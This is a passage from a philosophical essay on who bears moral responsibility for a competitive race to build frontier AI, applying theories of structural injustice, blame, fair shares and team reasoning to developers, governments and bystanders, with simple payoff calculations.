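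So there is less reason to spare the developer from blame than to spare either of the others. Young writes that executives "rightly become indignant" when activists blame them for sweatshops, because they did not create the system. The head of a frontier laboratory didn't create the race alone either, but someone who decides how fast a company develops a technology they think could be catastrophic has much less right to be indignant when blamed for that decision.

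Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused tend to look for somebody else to accuse, and she wanted them to work together. The worry applies to a race, where every participant has a rival to accuse. But it only gives critics a reason to be careful about when and how they blame a company. The company could still deserve the blame, and its rivals might be more willing to cooperate if they saw that breaking an agreement had consequences. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility but rejects several of the assumptions behind Young's division into two models.

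### Rivals who have to cooperate

On Young's account, rivals can share responsibility without having a common project. Their responsibility comes from belonging to a system of "cooperation and competition" in which people pursue their own aims and affect each other's options. Rival AI developers belong to such a system. Because Young doesn't require them to intend a joint action, her account can apply to rivals whom Kutz's complicity principle mostly doesn't cover.

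It is harder to see how rivals could carry out this responsibility. A shopper who joins a campaign gives up a few evenings and perhaps pays more for a shirt, but the first developer to hold back may lose its position. Rivals can still want the same rule, as when a decent factory owner is better off if the law makes every factory install fire exits. In both payoff tables, each developer prefers mutual care to a mutual race, but if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must enforce the rule.

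Young usually treats government as the means of collective action, although she adds that states are not the only means. No government stands above the United States and China. She suggests that the international community should perhaps find ways to sanction states that don't punish abusive factories, but it would struggle to sanction either of the world's two most powerful countries. Those two would have to accept rules because they thought the rules were good for them.

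### A structural harm with injustices inside it

Young's definition of structural injustice fits only part of the race. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, quote the definition from her 2011 book. It requires that social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes give other people power or wider opportunities. For example, Sandy loses her home in a housing market that makes some property developers rich.

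If AI escaped human control and killed everyone, the developers' executives would die along with everybody else. This would be an enormous harm with structural causes, but it would not be a structural injustice as Young defines it, because it would not divide people into those the structure harms and those it benefits.

The race does create injustices of the kind Young describes. A developer's shareholders accept a risk of extinction in return for a chance of great wealth, while a farmer in Brazil faces the same risk with little prospect of that wealth and no say in the decision. The race could also end with one company or state in control of everyone else, which would clearly be domination. Lin and Chen widen Young's definition to cover undeserved burdens such as exploitation, and a risk imposed by others could count as such a burden. But they keep the contrast between people who carry the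 burdens and people who benefit.

The race is therefore best described as a structural harm that contains some structural injustices. Young's reasoning about responsibility covers all of it, because she bases responsibility on contributing to a process, and a person can contribute to a process that endangers everyone. Her reply to the suggestion that Sandy was merely unlucky also applies. People are creating the danger of an AI race, unlike that of an asteroid, and some of them have predicted it in writing.

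However, extending Young's account to an AI race requires a different explanation of what is wrong. Young objects to the housing market because its terms are unfair to people like Sandy. If everybody faced the same risk from AI, stood to gain the same amount and had agreed to go ahead, the race might be foolish without being unfair to anyone. But most people have not agreed, so the objection can instead be that the race imposes serious risks on them without their consent.

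Shared danger makes it easier to argue for common rules in an AI race, because the head of an AI company could not escape a loss of control and so has a selfish reason to want them as well as a moral one. A shopper in Chicago, by contrast, is safe from a fire in a factory in Manila, so campaigners have to appeal to her sense of justice.

### How others have applied Young to AI

The philosophers who have applied Young's account to AI have mostly focused on bias and working conditions. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted medical costs as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. Some possible explanations for the difference in spending don't involve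 a racist doctor. For example, Black patients may live further from a hospital or trust the medical system less.

Himmelreich and Lim think that people can owe a remedy for structural injustice without being to blame for it, though they allow that some people may also be to blame. They compare this to accidentally spilling water on someone's laptop and still having to pay for the repair. A company that releases a model early to beat a rival does so on purpose, so the comparison does not show that it has an excuse.

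They also argue that wealthy companies decide which problems AI researchers work on and fund much of the research into whether AI is ethical. They are concerned about the power that companies have over everyone else. They do not discuss rivalry between developers, so they leave open whether a company could give up some of this power without handing it to a competitor.

Lin and Chen trace how existing inequalities enter a medical AI system, from the choice of problem through data collection and testing to its use in hospitals. Funding shows how inequality can affect the choice of problem. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Lin and Chen reject the view that AI bias is a software fault for engineers to fix, and conclude that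 everyone who takes part in the structure should join in changing it. One could study a race in the same way, by identifying where in a model's development the fear of rivals changes a decision. This would help to distinguish the participants who create the pressure from those who only pass it on.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to discussing a race. She combines Young with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone shares responsibility for identifying common problems and solving them through public argument. Drawing on a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she compares the people who label training data, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, with the garment workers Young wrote about. Both groups have short contracts, very long hours and wages at or below subsistence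 level. She also wants the law changed to slow AI development "so that we do not lose control over it".

Buddeberg mentions competition only in passing. She notes that fear of being overtaken by China strengthens the AI industry's position, and that people often cite this fear as an argument against European regulation. In a footnote on military AI, she sees a "striking parallel" with the nuclear arms race, because one side's possible use of these systems seems to force the others to acquire them. But she doesn't ask whether being forced in this way would excuse anyone, or how the sides could stop.

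Her remedy is an alliance of workers and citizens who are "not on the winning side". Young would ask the companies to join too, and their help matters more in a race because they and their governments directly control the pace. An alliance in one country might persuade its own government to slow AI down, but developers elsewhere could continue. Buddeberg observes that politicians already tend to weaken laws on supply chain abuses, arguing that local businesses must stay competitive. Politicians would raise the same objection to any law that slowed only their own country's developers.

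## Objections to Young's account and the alternatives to it

Young thought that people who fail to act on their responsibility for a structure deserve criticism but not blame. She died before finishing *Responsibility for Justice*, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and the book appeared with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who rejected this distinction between criticism and blame. Nussbaum's objection gives a reason to blame participants in a race who neglect a duty to change it.

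### How a neglected duty becomes a ground for blame

Browne, in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), quotes Nussbaum's argument and disputes it. Applied to a race, with its assumptions spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. In January, a developer ought to help change the terms of the race, for example by backing a common rule on testing.
2. It could do so at a reasonable cost.
3. By December, it has done nothing.
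4. It has therefore failed to do something it ought to have done, and so has done something wrong.
5. It has no good excuse for this failure, so it deserves blame.

Nussbaum's own contribution is step 4, which she thinks follows from the logic of "ought". The blame is for the year of inaction and is separate from any blame for racing. A developer might have a good excuse for a hurried release but none for ignoring a rule that would have removed the need to hurry, since a rule that binds everyone doesn't give the developer's rivals a lead. If the developer had backed the rule but failed to get it adopted, the argument would give no reason to blame it.

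Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, add that a duty without blame would be unfair and would give people little reason to act. They imagine a country that can't afford to improve its workers' conditions because it wasted money on its army. If duties depended only on present capacity, more prudent countries would have to bear more of the cost. Likewise, a developer that had spent everything on chips could leave safety research to a rival that had saved. And a company that expects no blame next year for what it does now has little reason to make sacrifices this year.

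A defender of Young could reply that her kind of responsibility always concerns the present and future, so it could lapse once the chance to act has gone. This involves no contradiction, just as "Tomorrow is Sunday" can be true on Saturday and false on Sunday. But a developer could then let each year's responsibility lapse in turn and never be answerable for failing to act.

Browne gives a better reply, using the example of Rosa, who rents a house near London because she works there and takes part in a market that prices other people out. Rosa may take part in thousands of unjust structures, and if she were at fault for each one she did nothing about, she could never avoid fault. Browne therefore prefers an imperfect responsibility, which lets people choose where to help. This protects someone who uses a chatbot at work from fault, but it does much less for a frontier developer, because the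 race is its main activity and even an imperfect responsibility rules out never helping at all.

Young could also accept Nussbaum's point, as Gunnemyr observes in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020). Young's main aim was to show that responsibility for a structure doesn't originate in fault, and that could still be true. Gunnemyr gives the example of a chief executive who takes over a company in financial trouble. The trouble isn't the executive's fault, but she deserves blame if she neglects it. The same would apply to someone who recently took over a frontier laboratory.

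Blame may still be the wrong response to some failures. The political theorist Maeve McKeown told The Irish Times (2024) that blame is sometimes too strong and overlooks people's reasons for not acting. For example, a developer might have avoided talks with its rivals because its lawyers feared breaking competition law. That would be a fair reason, though the developer could still have asked a government to convene the talks.

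### Tracing a harm to its contributors

Nussbaum's argument doesn't settle how much blame participants deserve for the race itself. Young thought that people mostly aren't to blame for structural harms because nobody can trace those harms to particular people. Barry and Macdonald, whom Browne discusses, think this standard for blame is too strict. If ten people push a rock downhill onto a car when five would have been enough, the owner can hold all ten liable.

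The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni adapts Parfit's harmless torturers into a case closer to a race. Fifty million people each have a switch that turns on their house lights and also sends an imperceptible charge through a torture machine. To light their houses without adding to the victim's pain, they must all organise to rewire the network. Each householder can fairly say they had no other way to light the house, but that doesn't explain why they never tried to arrange the rewiring. Similarly, competitive pressure doesn't explain why a developer never sought common rules.

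Browne replies that the householders' link to the victim is too direct for their case to be a structural injustice. She agrees that they are liable, but denies that people like Rosa resemble them. Frontier developers are more like the householders, because their contributions are much easier to trace than Rosa's.

Browne also points out that a harm can become traceable. Fifty years ago, people could not have known how their actions were changing the climate, but better science has since made some of those connections clear. Changes in technology can have the opposite effect, as when people hand decisions to neural networks that nobody fully understands. In a race, records of tests and release decisions would let outsiders work out who put pressure on whom. A developer that keeps no records, or hides them, makes itself harder to blame. This is a good reason to require these records now, before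 anyone knows whether there will be a harm to trace.

### Capable bystanders

Young holds that all participants in an unjust structure share responsibility for changing it, and that only participants do. Gunnemyr rejects both claims.

To show that outsiders can be responsible too, Gunnemyr uses McKeown's example of Thai brothels, whose owners buy teenage girls from their parents and make them work off the price. A group with no connection to this trade seems to have a responsibility to disrupt it if it can do so with little sacrifice. McKeown answers that the global economy connects everyone to everyone else. Gunnemyr therefore imagines scientists who have lived outside that economy for years and have invented something that would greatly help garment workers. They too would seem to have a responsibility to put it to use if they could do so with little sacrifice by anyone. He also sees a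 tension in Young's account, because she treats people's power as relevant to what they should do about an injustice but not to whether they are responsible for it.

For a race, this brings in states that have no frontier developer. Some of them take part anyway by supplying chips or electricity. But suppose one plays no part, and Washington and Beijing both trust it. It could host talks, lend inspectors or draft a treaty. Young's account gives it no responsibility to do any of this, whereas on Gunnemyr's view, being able to help without unreasonable sacrifice can be enough to make it responsible. Gädeke (2021) takes a position in between, arguing in *Who Should Fight Domination?* that bystanders who play no part in domination have a limited responsibility to support the struggle against it. A limited responsibility seems right for most states, since they cannot make either power sign anything.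 But unlike Gunnemyr's scientists, they share the danger, so they also have a selfish reason to help.

Capacity also matters for people who leave a race. Gunnemyr asks whether shareholders lose their responsibility when they sell their shares, and leaves the question open. If capacity can make someone responsible, a researcher who resigns from a frontier laboratory may still have a duty to speak, because she still knows what happens there.

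Gunnemyr also argues that some participants in a structure have no responsibility to change it. Many of the girls in the brothels have no reasonable opportunity to do so, and it would be wrong even to criticise them for not trying. Other participants have a responsibility, but something else outweighs it. A garment worker who joined a union might manage on less money, but her family might not. He therefore suggests that participants have a *pro tanto* duty, meaning one that other duties can outweigh, unless they have no reasonable opportunity to act on it.

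A data labeller on a short contract may have no opportunity to influence the AI race. An engineer's duty to support her family may outweigh her duty to speak out, though she should still do what carries little risk for her, such as answering an inspector honestly. A company has a weaker case for putting its duty to its shareholders first, because shareholders who earn less are not in the position of a family that can't pay for food, and a rule that also binds the company's rivals may cost them little.

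Gunnemyr thinks participation seems to matter only because participants usually have some other connection to the injustice. They help cause it, are morally responsible for it, benefit from it, could do something about it, or have ties to its victims. A frontier developer contributes to the race, hopes to profit from it and can influence it, so it is responsible on several of these grounds.

### Who could change the terms

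Young's examples include both people who could do little about an injustice and people who could do a lot. McKeown separates these situations by defining three kinds of structural injustice:

- It is *pure* if nobody intended or could have foreseen it and nobody has the capacity to remedy it.
- It is *avoidable* if people could foresee it and some agents have the capacity to remedy it but fail to do so.
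- It is *deliberate* if powerful agents could remedy it but intentionally keep it going because they benefit.

She holds the powerful agents morally responsible in avoidable and deliberate cases, so they may deserve blame. Housing is her example of an avoidable injustice. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases, which suggests that governments could do much more. She considers sweatshops deliberate, because the big clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap and write weak standards for themselves. She doubts that any pure cases exist, though climate change may be one, because dealing with it may require everyone to help build a different economic system.

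The AI race is not a pure case, because several of its leading participants have described the danger in writing. It is less clear that anyone can remedy it, since each participant says it can't do so alone. But one landlord can't end a housing crisis either, and McKeown still counts landlords among the agents who could act. A few developers and two governments could together change the terms of the race without replacing the economy. The race is therefore best classed as avoidable. Each leading participant is responsible for doing its part to change the terms, and can be blamed if it doesn't try.

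Parts of the race may also be deliberate. A developer can want to win without wanting the race to be dangerous, and might welcome a safer way to win. But a company that fought a safety rule to protect its lead, or exaggerated a rival's progress to attract public money, would be keeping the race dangerous for its own benefit. McKeown thinks an attempt to do this can be blameworthy even if it fails.

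Bufacchi objects that McKeown's concept of intention needs more analysis, and a technology race shows why. Two companies might oppose the same bill, one to protect its lead and the other because it thinks the bill would not improve safety. Knowing whether either company had proposed a better rule would help distinguish their intentions.

McKeown also borrows the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's idea that power depends on other people's support. Landlords can evict tenants because courts and police back them. Frontier developers similarly depend on investors, chip makers and governments, which could make their support conditional on safety. So more participants could alter the race than the developers suggest.

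### What each role requires

Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, bases responsibility on social roles. She defines a role as a set of expectations that come with a person's relationships and that people enforce through rewards and penalties. A teacher, for example, has relationships with students, parents and a head teacher. The expectations attached to a role never settle every detail, so each person forms a "role-ideal", their own idea of how to perform the role well. Zheng thinks performing a role well includes asking what it is for and pushing its boundaries to make the wider system more just.

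On her account, people are accountable for a structure because it consists of them performing their roles. They are accountable even if their individual actions make no causal difference. So an engineer who took a job can't escape accountability by saying that somebody else would have taken it.

Applied to a race, Zheng's account would require different things of different people:

- **A chief executive** deals with a board, investors, staff and government. She could tell investors that release dates depend on test results, ask the board for authority to delay, and tell officials which common rule would let the company slow down.
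- **A researcher** could refuse to sign a safety claim that the evidence doesn't support, publish test methods that rivals can use, and organise colleagues who share her concerns.
- **A regulator** could ask which powers the agency lacks, request them publicly, and compare findings with regulators abroad. Nobody would expect the regulator to build safer models.

Efforts by people in different roles can help each other. Zheng gives the example of a sympathetic university dean who has more room to act when professors sign an open letter and students protest. A letter from researchers could help a chief executive in the same way, because she could show the board that the company might lose its staff if it keeps racing.

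One problem with basing responsibility on roles is that roles help keep a race going. Investors may think a good chief executive is one who wins, and she may agree. Young refused to base responsibility on roles partly because they tend to preserve an unjust system. Zheng replies that a role's powers can also help change the system, but she admits that people can change a role for the worse. A chief executive's role therefore gives her particular opportunities to act, but she needs reasons from outside the role to decide whether the race should slow down.

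Zheng separates being accountable for putting something right from being at fault for it. She allows that people can deserve blame for part of a structural injustice, but thinks this is usually hard to establish except in egregious cases. Like Young, she accepts that competition constrains companies. Releasing a model that had failed its safety tests might still be egregious enough to establish blame. Competition also helps developers raise money and recruit. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, makes the more general complaint that philosophers treat structures only as constraints on action.

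### Guilt, integrity and stands that may fail

Another objection is that people could not use Young's account because it leaves out the emotions that move them to act. A well-off homeowner might be told about Sandy, the single mother who can't find a flat, and then told that nobody blames him but that he should join a campaign for cheaper housing. A decent person would probably feel some guilt anyway. If he felt none, it is hard to see what would move him to join. Compassion might, but someone who cared about Sandy would also feel bad later if he had done nothing.

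Young herself described four ways people avoid responsibility, all of them familiar from technology races. People say that larger forces leave them no choice, that their own part makes no difference, that they have more immediate duties, or that the problem is somebody else's job. If they say these things to avoid feeling guilty, promising not to blame them may not be enough to make them stop.

Some evidence supports each side. Barry and Ferracioli observe that the anti-sweatshop movement gained support by blaming large companies such as Nike, though they don't measure the effect. But Joana Duarte and José Pinto-Gouveia found that nurses more prone to empathy-based guilt were especially vulnerable to burnout. Guilt may therefore motivate people for a while and then exhaust them. Blame could also make a race worse if an executive decides that a reckless rival must not win.

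Some people act from integrity instead, and refuse to be part of something wrong whatever difference it makes. In a well-known example by Bernard Williams, a warlord will shoot 20 innocent people unless a man called Jim shoots one of them. Jim may be unable to do it, even though refusing means 19 more deaths. An engineer might similarly resign from a laboratory that could replace her in a month. But a refusal can make the outcome worse, as Jim's does, and a careful developer that withdrew might leave the race to more reckless ones. Integrity is therefore a safer reason for speaking out than for leaving without considering who will take over.

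Goodin and Barry (2021), in *Responsibility for structural injustice*, defend a similar idea. They reject Young's view that responsibility for structural injustice mostly concerns the future, and her contrast between individual responsibility for the past and collective responsibility for the future. But they agree with her much less developed suggestion that people should take a stand against structural injustice even if doing so will probably be futile. An employee can therefore have a reason to object publicly even if she expects her employer to carry on.

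A developer's stand against racing may be less futile than it looks. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer needed to be 80 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it did better to hold back itself. If a public commitment raised a rival's confidence from 70 to 85 per cent, the rival would do better to stop racing. But the rival would have little reason to believe a commitment if the developer sacrificed nothing by making it and nobody could check it.

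### The accounts compared

Under all of these accounts, a frontier developer can have some responsibility for changing the race. The accounts differ more on bystanders, people with little power, and blame.

| Account | Who is responsible | For what | Is blame possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Everyone who takes part | Joining with others to change the structure | Only for ordinary wrongdoing, under the liability model |
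| Nussbaum | Participants who are in a position to help | Helping to change the structure | Yes, if they let the chance pass |
| Barry and Ferracioli | Those who help to sustain unjust rules and could support reform without great cost | Bearing some of the cost of reform | Yes |
| Gunnemyr | Participants with a reasonable opportunity to act, and some capable bystanders | Changing the structure, unless a stronger duty outweighs this | Yes, for some participants |
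| McKeown | Powerful agents, in avoidable and deliberate cases | Failing to remedy the injustice, or keeping it going | Yes |
| Zheng | Everyone, through their social roles | Pushing the boundaries of those roles | Yes, but it is usually hard to establish |
| Goodin and Barry | People generally | Taking a stand, even if it is likely to fail | Yes, since they reject Young's case for looking mostly forward |
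| The objection from emotion | Anyone with a strong reason to resist, such as integrity | Refusing to support the structure, or joining others to change it | Yes, and guilt can help to motivate people |

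## What one participant owes when the others may not hold back

A developer that accepts a duty to help change the race must still decide how to behave in the meantime, without knowing what its rivals will do. Philosophers and game theorists have suggested at least five answers:

- Hold back whatever the others do.
- Race until something binds the others too.
- Do a fair share and no more.
- Cooperate with whoever else is cooperating.
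- Work to create the missing agreement.

A developer can accept more than one of these, because they partly concern different questions, such as whether to tell an inspector the truth and whether to pause for six months.

### Holding back regardless

The simplest reason to hold back alone is that a rival's wrongdoing doesn't make one's own permissible. If endangering strangers is wrong, it is still wrong when a rival is endangering them too.

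Liam Murphy is best known for arguing for a limit on what people owe when others don't help, but he doesn't apply that limit to rules such as the one against killing. In *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, Murphy (2000) writes that under such rules "we are not in it together, but each on our own". Sharing the burden of not killing would be like expecting four parents, from two families that have never met, to treat all their children fairly as a group.

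A developer shouldn't hide an accident from an inspector or release a model it knows to be seriously dangerous, even if every rival does so. It is less clear that moving fast is wrong in the same way, since releasing a model a month sooner may add only a little risk. Slowing down may also fail to protect anyone if a more reckless company takes the lead. A developer that slows down anyway can reply that each company is responsible for its own conduct. But if it slowed down to protect strangers, it has a reason to care whether doing so made them safer.

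### Racing until something binds the others

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, gives the classic defence of waiting for others. He imagines people living without a government. Each fears attack, and the safest course is often to strike first. Reason requires them to seek peace, and to give up as much of their freedom as others are willing to give up. Hobbes thinks these "laws of nature" always bind a person's desires (*in foro interno*) but not always their actions (*in foro externo*), because someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

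Hobbes attaches conditions that a racing developer would have to meet to rely on this. It must make an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to bring peace about. If it has good enough assurance that others will hold back and still races, it "seeketh not peace, but war". Once it has signed an agreement, only something that happens afterwards can release it, so a developer that made a safety pledge alongside rivals it already distrusted can't later cite that distrust as its reason for breaking the pledge.

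Hobbes also answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable for people to break agreements whenever doing so benefits them. He replies that breaking an agreement is foolish if the other side has already done its part or somebody can enforce it. Nobody would knowingly accept a promise-breaker as an ally, and it isn't sensible to rely on others accepting one by mistake. A developer that broke a joint pause might gain a few months and then find that no one would make another agreement with it.

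The defence that others may not hold back suits states better than companies. Hobbes was thinking of people who might be killed, while a company that holds back risks losing customers. A government that fears conquest is closer to the case he had in mind, and he compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. Companies in the same country can also ask their government to restrain them all, but the United States and China have no government above them to ask.

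Even between states, Hobbes goes further than most people would. He thinks nothing is unjust where there is no common power, which would permit each state to do to bystanders whatever it thought necessary. A farmer in Brazil hasn't threatened either state, and it is hard to see how the states' fear of each other could remove his claim not to be endangered.

### When everyone is waiting

Suppose every participant accepts the advice to wait, and each cites the others as the reason. In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, Robert Goodin (2012) argues that when people ought to undertake a joint venture, the unwillingness of others excuses anyone who was genuinely willing to do their part provided the others did theirs. But when everyone is unwilling, they can't all be excused by each other's unwillingness.

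Suppose developers A and B ought to pause together. If A would pause provided B did, but B would race regardless, only A has an excuse for racing. If both would race regardless, neither can blame the other's unwillingness, since each would have raced even with a willing partner. If each would pause provided the other did, they are racing only because neither knows the other is willing, and each ought to try to find out.

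The fact that rivals won't slow down therefore excuses a developer only if it would slow down when they did, which critics rarely get a chance to test. Even then, it excuses the developer only from the joint effort to slow down, not from safety tests it can run alone.

### A fair share and no more

Some obligations in a race are more like contributing to a shared fund than pausing development. Suppose five developers ought to fund $100 million of safety research that all of them could use. A fair share is $20 million each. If two refuse to pay, the other three could stop at $20 million each, leaving the project $40 million short, or pay about $33 million each to cover the gap.

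Murphy thinks people who have done their share may stop there, even if others have not done theirs. Under his "compliance condition", which applies to beneficence (the duty to benefit other people), a person should not owe more when others fail to do their part than they would if everyone did it.

Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests Murphy's view with a case in which two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning. Each could save a child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. On Murphy's view, Jane may save one child and leave the other, which Horton finds highly counter-intuitive.

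Horton agrees that it is unfair to ask Jane to do more than her share. Murphy had doubted whether "unfair" was strictly the right word, since the demanding rule treats everyone alike. Horton replies with the case of Jake, a prisoner who works an extra month in return for extra rations. The warden then demands a second month. That is unfair to Jake even if the warden does the same to every prisoner. But unfairness is a matter of degree, and a small unfairness to Jane matters much less than a child's life. If saving the second child would require a great sacrifice from her, the unfairness might be enough to let her refuse.

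A blog post, *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), makes the related objection that if people who did their part shouldn't suffer for others' failings, neither should those who need help, who will suffer much more. Writers on climate change often reach a similar conclusion. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (Hohl and Roser, 2011) argues that the human rights violations caused by dangerous warming give willing countries a reason to make up for what unwilling ones fail to do. *A Changing Moral Climate* argues that capable states should cut their emissions by more than they would have to if every state complied.

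An extra $13 million is little to a company that spends billions on computing, so the three willing developers should probably pay it. But a developer that slows down twice as much because its rival won't slow down at all may only fall behind twice as fast. Cutting emissions is different, because an extra tonne cut by one country to make up for its neighbour usually means less carbon in the air. So a participant has better reason to do more than its share of research, testing and persuasion than of slowing down.

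### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Even people with the best intentions can get stuck in a race. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, explains this with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The numbers show how good the overall result is:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

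The best result requires both to push. But if neither pushes, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, because pushing alone would lower the total from 6 to 0. An act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its own consequences, could not fault either of them.

The prisoner's dilemma from the opening section has the same structure once we add the two developers' payoffs together. The total is 6 if both are careful, 1 if only one is, and 2 if both race. So even developers that cared about each other's interests as much as their own could end up racing, because if either slowed down alone, the total would fall from 2 to 1.

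Regan's solution is to choose partners before choosing an act. Each person should be ready to cooperate, identify who else is ready, and predict how the rest will behave. They should then find the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour, and do their part in it. Regan contrasts this with act-utilitarianism, which treats other people's conduct as a given and so ignores the possibility of a common effort. He also contrasts it with rules that assume everyone will join in, because people who follow them may be doing their part in an effort that does not exist.

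Suppose, as before, that five developers each carry an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 9.6 per cent. Three of them are willing to cut their own risk to 1 per cent by working more slowly. If the other two carry on unchanged, the total falls to about 6.8 per cent. If the other two expand to fill the gap and their risk rises to 3 per cent each, the total is 8.7 per cent, which is still an improvement. At 4 per cent each, it is 10.6 per cent, and the three have made things worse. The break-even point is about 3.5 per cent each. Above that, the three should look for another plan, such as sharing safety research or pressing for a law that covers all five.

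If a willing participant finds no partners, Regan thinks it should do the best it can alone. He quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, where a lone volunteer can only offer to serve and stand ready.

Finding out who is willing to cooperate is the hard part. Cooperation can fail because Poof is selfish, because he misunderstands the situation, or because he wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish. Cooperation seems to require an endless series of beliefs, in which Poof knows that Whiff is willing, Whiff knows that Poof knows this, and so on. Regan thinks a few correct beliefs are enough, as long as nobody is wrong about what anyone else believes.

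Developers can't avoid this problem by adopting a simpler rule. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* summarises Regan's proof that no theory that prescribes only outward acts, such as pushing or not pushing, can guarantee the best joint result. "Slow down" and "keep racing" also prescribe only outward acts. A participant that follows either without looking for partners may miss an available agreement.

### What should we do?

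The economist Michael Bacharach studied games like Whiff and Poof's under the name "Hi-Lo". It seems obvious that both should push, but standard game theory can't quite explain why. Each should push if the other will, so the reasoning is circular. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), Bacharach proposed that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what they will do?", and then do their part in the answer. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, who edited the book after his death, have developed this idea of team reasoning in their own work.

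Team reasoning also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. A team reasoner asks what both developers should do and concludes that they should be careful, since that gives them 6 together rather than 2. But a team reasoner may not be sure that the other developer reasons the same way. Bacharach dealt with this by giving each player a probability of following the team's plan. Sugden puts more weight on assurance, and thinks people have reason to do their part only if they can expect others to do theirs.

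Let *w* be the probability that each developer, independently, follows a plan of holding back. Otherwise it races. Both hold back with probability *w*², exactly one does with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and neither does with probability (1 − *w*)². The expected joint payoff is

6*w*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 6*w*² − 2*w* + 2.

If the plan is for both to race, the joint payoff is 2. Holding back is therefore the better plan when 6*w*² > 2*w*, that is, when *w* > 1/3.

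| *w* | Both hold back | Only one does | Neither does | Expected joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 1.84 |
| 33⅓% | 11% | 44% | 44% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 4.24 |

A self-interested developer, by contrast, never holds back in the prisoner's dilemma, and holds back in the assurance game only if it is at least 80 per cent confident in its rival. A team reasoner needs less confidence in the assurance game too. The same calculation with that game's numbers gives 10*w*² − 6*w* + 2, which exceeds 2 when *w* is above 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, then, two team reasoners will hold back where two self-interested developers would race.

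The joint payoff hides who pays when the plan fails. In the prisoner's dilemma with *w* at 50 per cent, a developer that holds back can expect 0, although the pair can expect 2.5 between them. To expect at least the 1 point that it would get from a mutual race, it needs *w* to be 2/3 or more. So a developer could fairly refuse to hold back at 50 per cent unless the others agreed to compensate it if they broke the plan. (Laboratory experiments give some idea of how many people really do cooperate when they expect others to.)

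### A team that serves itself

Companies that reason as a team can still harm everyone else. Two developers could ask "what should we do?" and decide to fix prices or work together to defeat a testing law. If defeating the law gave each of them 4 points, their combined total would be 8, compared with 6 if they were careful, and team reasoning alone would give them no reason to refuse.

The better plan depends on who counts as "we". Suppose that each developer that races does 1 point of harm to people outside the industry. Counting that harm, the total in the prisoner's dilemma is still 6 if both hold back, but falls to 0 if either or both race. Holding back can then never produce a lower total than a mutual race, so it is the better plan at any value of *w* above zero. If a single racer can do the full 2 points of harm that two would do, holding back is the better plan when *w* is above 25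 per cent. In both cases, holding back becomes the better plan at a lower level of trust than it would if outsiders were not counted. Very large harm to outsiders also strengthens the case for holding back alone, provided that doing so reduces the harm.

Regan's version avoids part of the problem because his cooperators aim at the best consequences for everyone. Companies don't usually have that aim, and an executive may sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the world. Outsiders therefore need to be able to see and object to the terms of any agreement between developers. A shared limit on untested releases would be easy to defend in public, but a shared limit on research spending by each company might be either a safety measure or a way of avoiding competition, and a regulator would have to find out which.

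### Creating the missing agreement

Often nobody can cooperate yet because there is no agreement to join. Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, assumes that only a moral agent can have a duty to act, and only if it can do what the duty requires. A loose set of rival developers can't make decisions as a group, so on her view it can't have a duty to pause. A single developer can't bring about a joint pause alone, so it can't have a duty to do so either, and the duty may seem to belong to nobody.

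Collins argues that each individual can instead have a collectivisation duty, which is a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once formed, the group has a duty of its own. In a race, steps towards forming a group might include drafting common rules, asking a government to convene talks, or helping to set up an inspectorate with authority over all the participants.

Her later book, *Group Duties* (2019), describes individual duties to act responsively towards others or to express willingness to do so. According to Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, she defines one agent as responsive to another if the first acts on the second with the aim of getting the second to respond to its own reasons or duties. Asking a rival what would persuade it to slow down, and then trying to provide that, would count as responsive, but merely watching what the rival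 does would not.

Björnsson doubts that a group needs a decision procedure before it can have a duty. He imagines strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. One wades in, others follow, and each adjusts to the people beside them until they form a human chain. They never agree on how to make decisions, yet it seems natural to say that they ought to save the swimmer. If he is right, we can say that frontier developers together ought to slow down, and can criticise them jointly if they don't. But developers may need formal arrangements that the strangers don't, because each stranger can see whether the next person is holding on, while a laboratory can't see most of what its rivals are doing.

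Someone who rejects team reasoning can still have this duty. In a reply to critics, Collins argues that people need not think as a "we" to help organise a joint action. Someone who thinks only about what she herself should do may well conclude that she should persuade others to join her. An executive can likewise decide to call for talks without feeling solidarity with the company's rivals.

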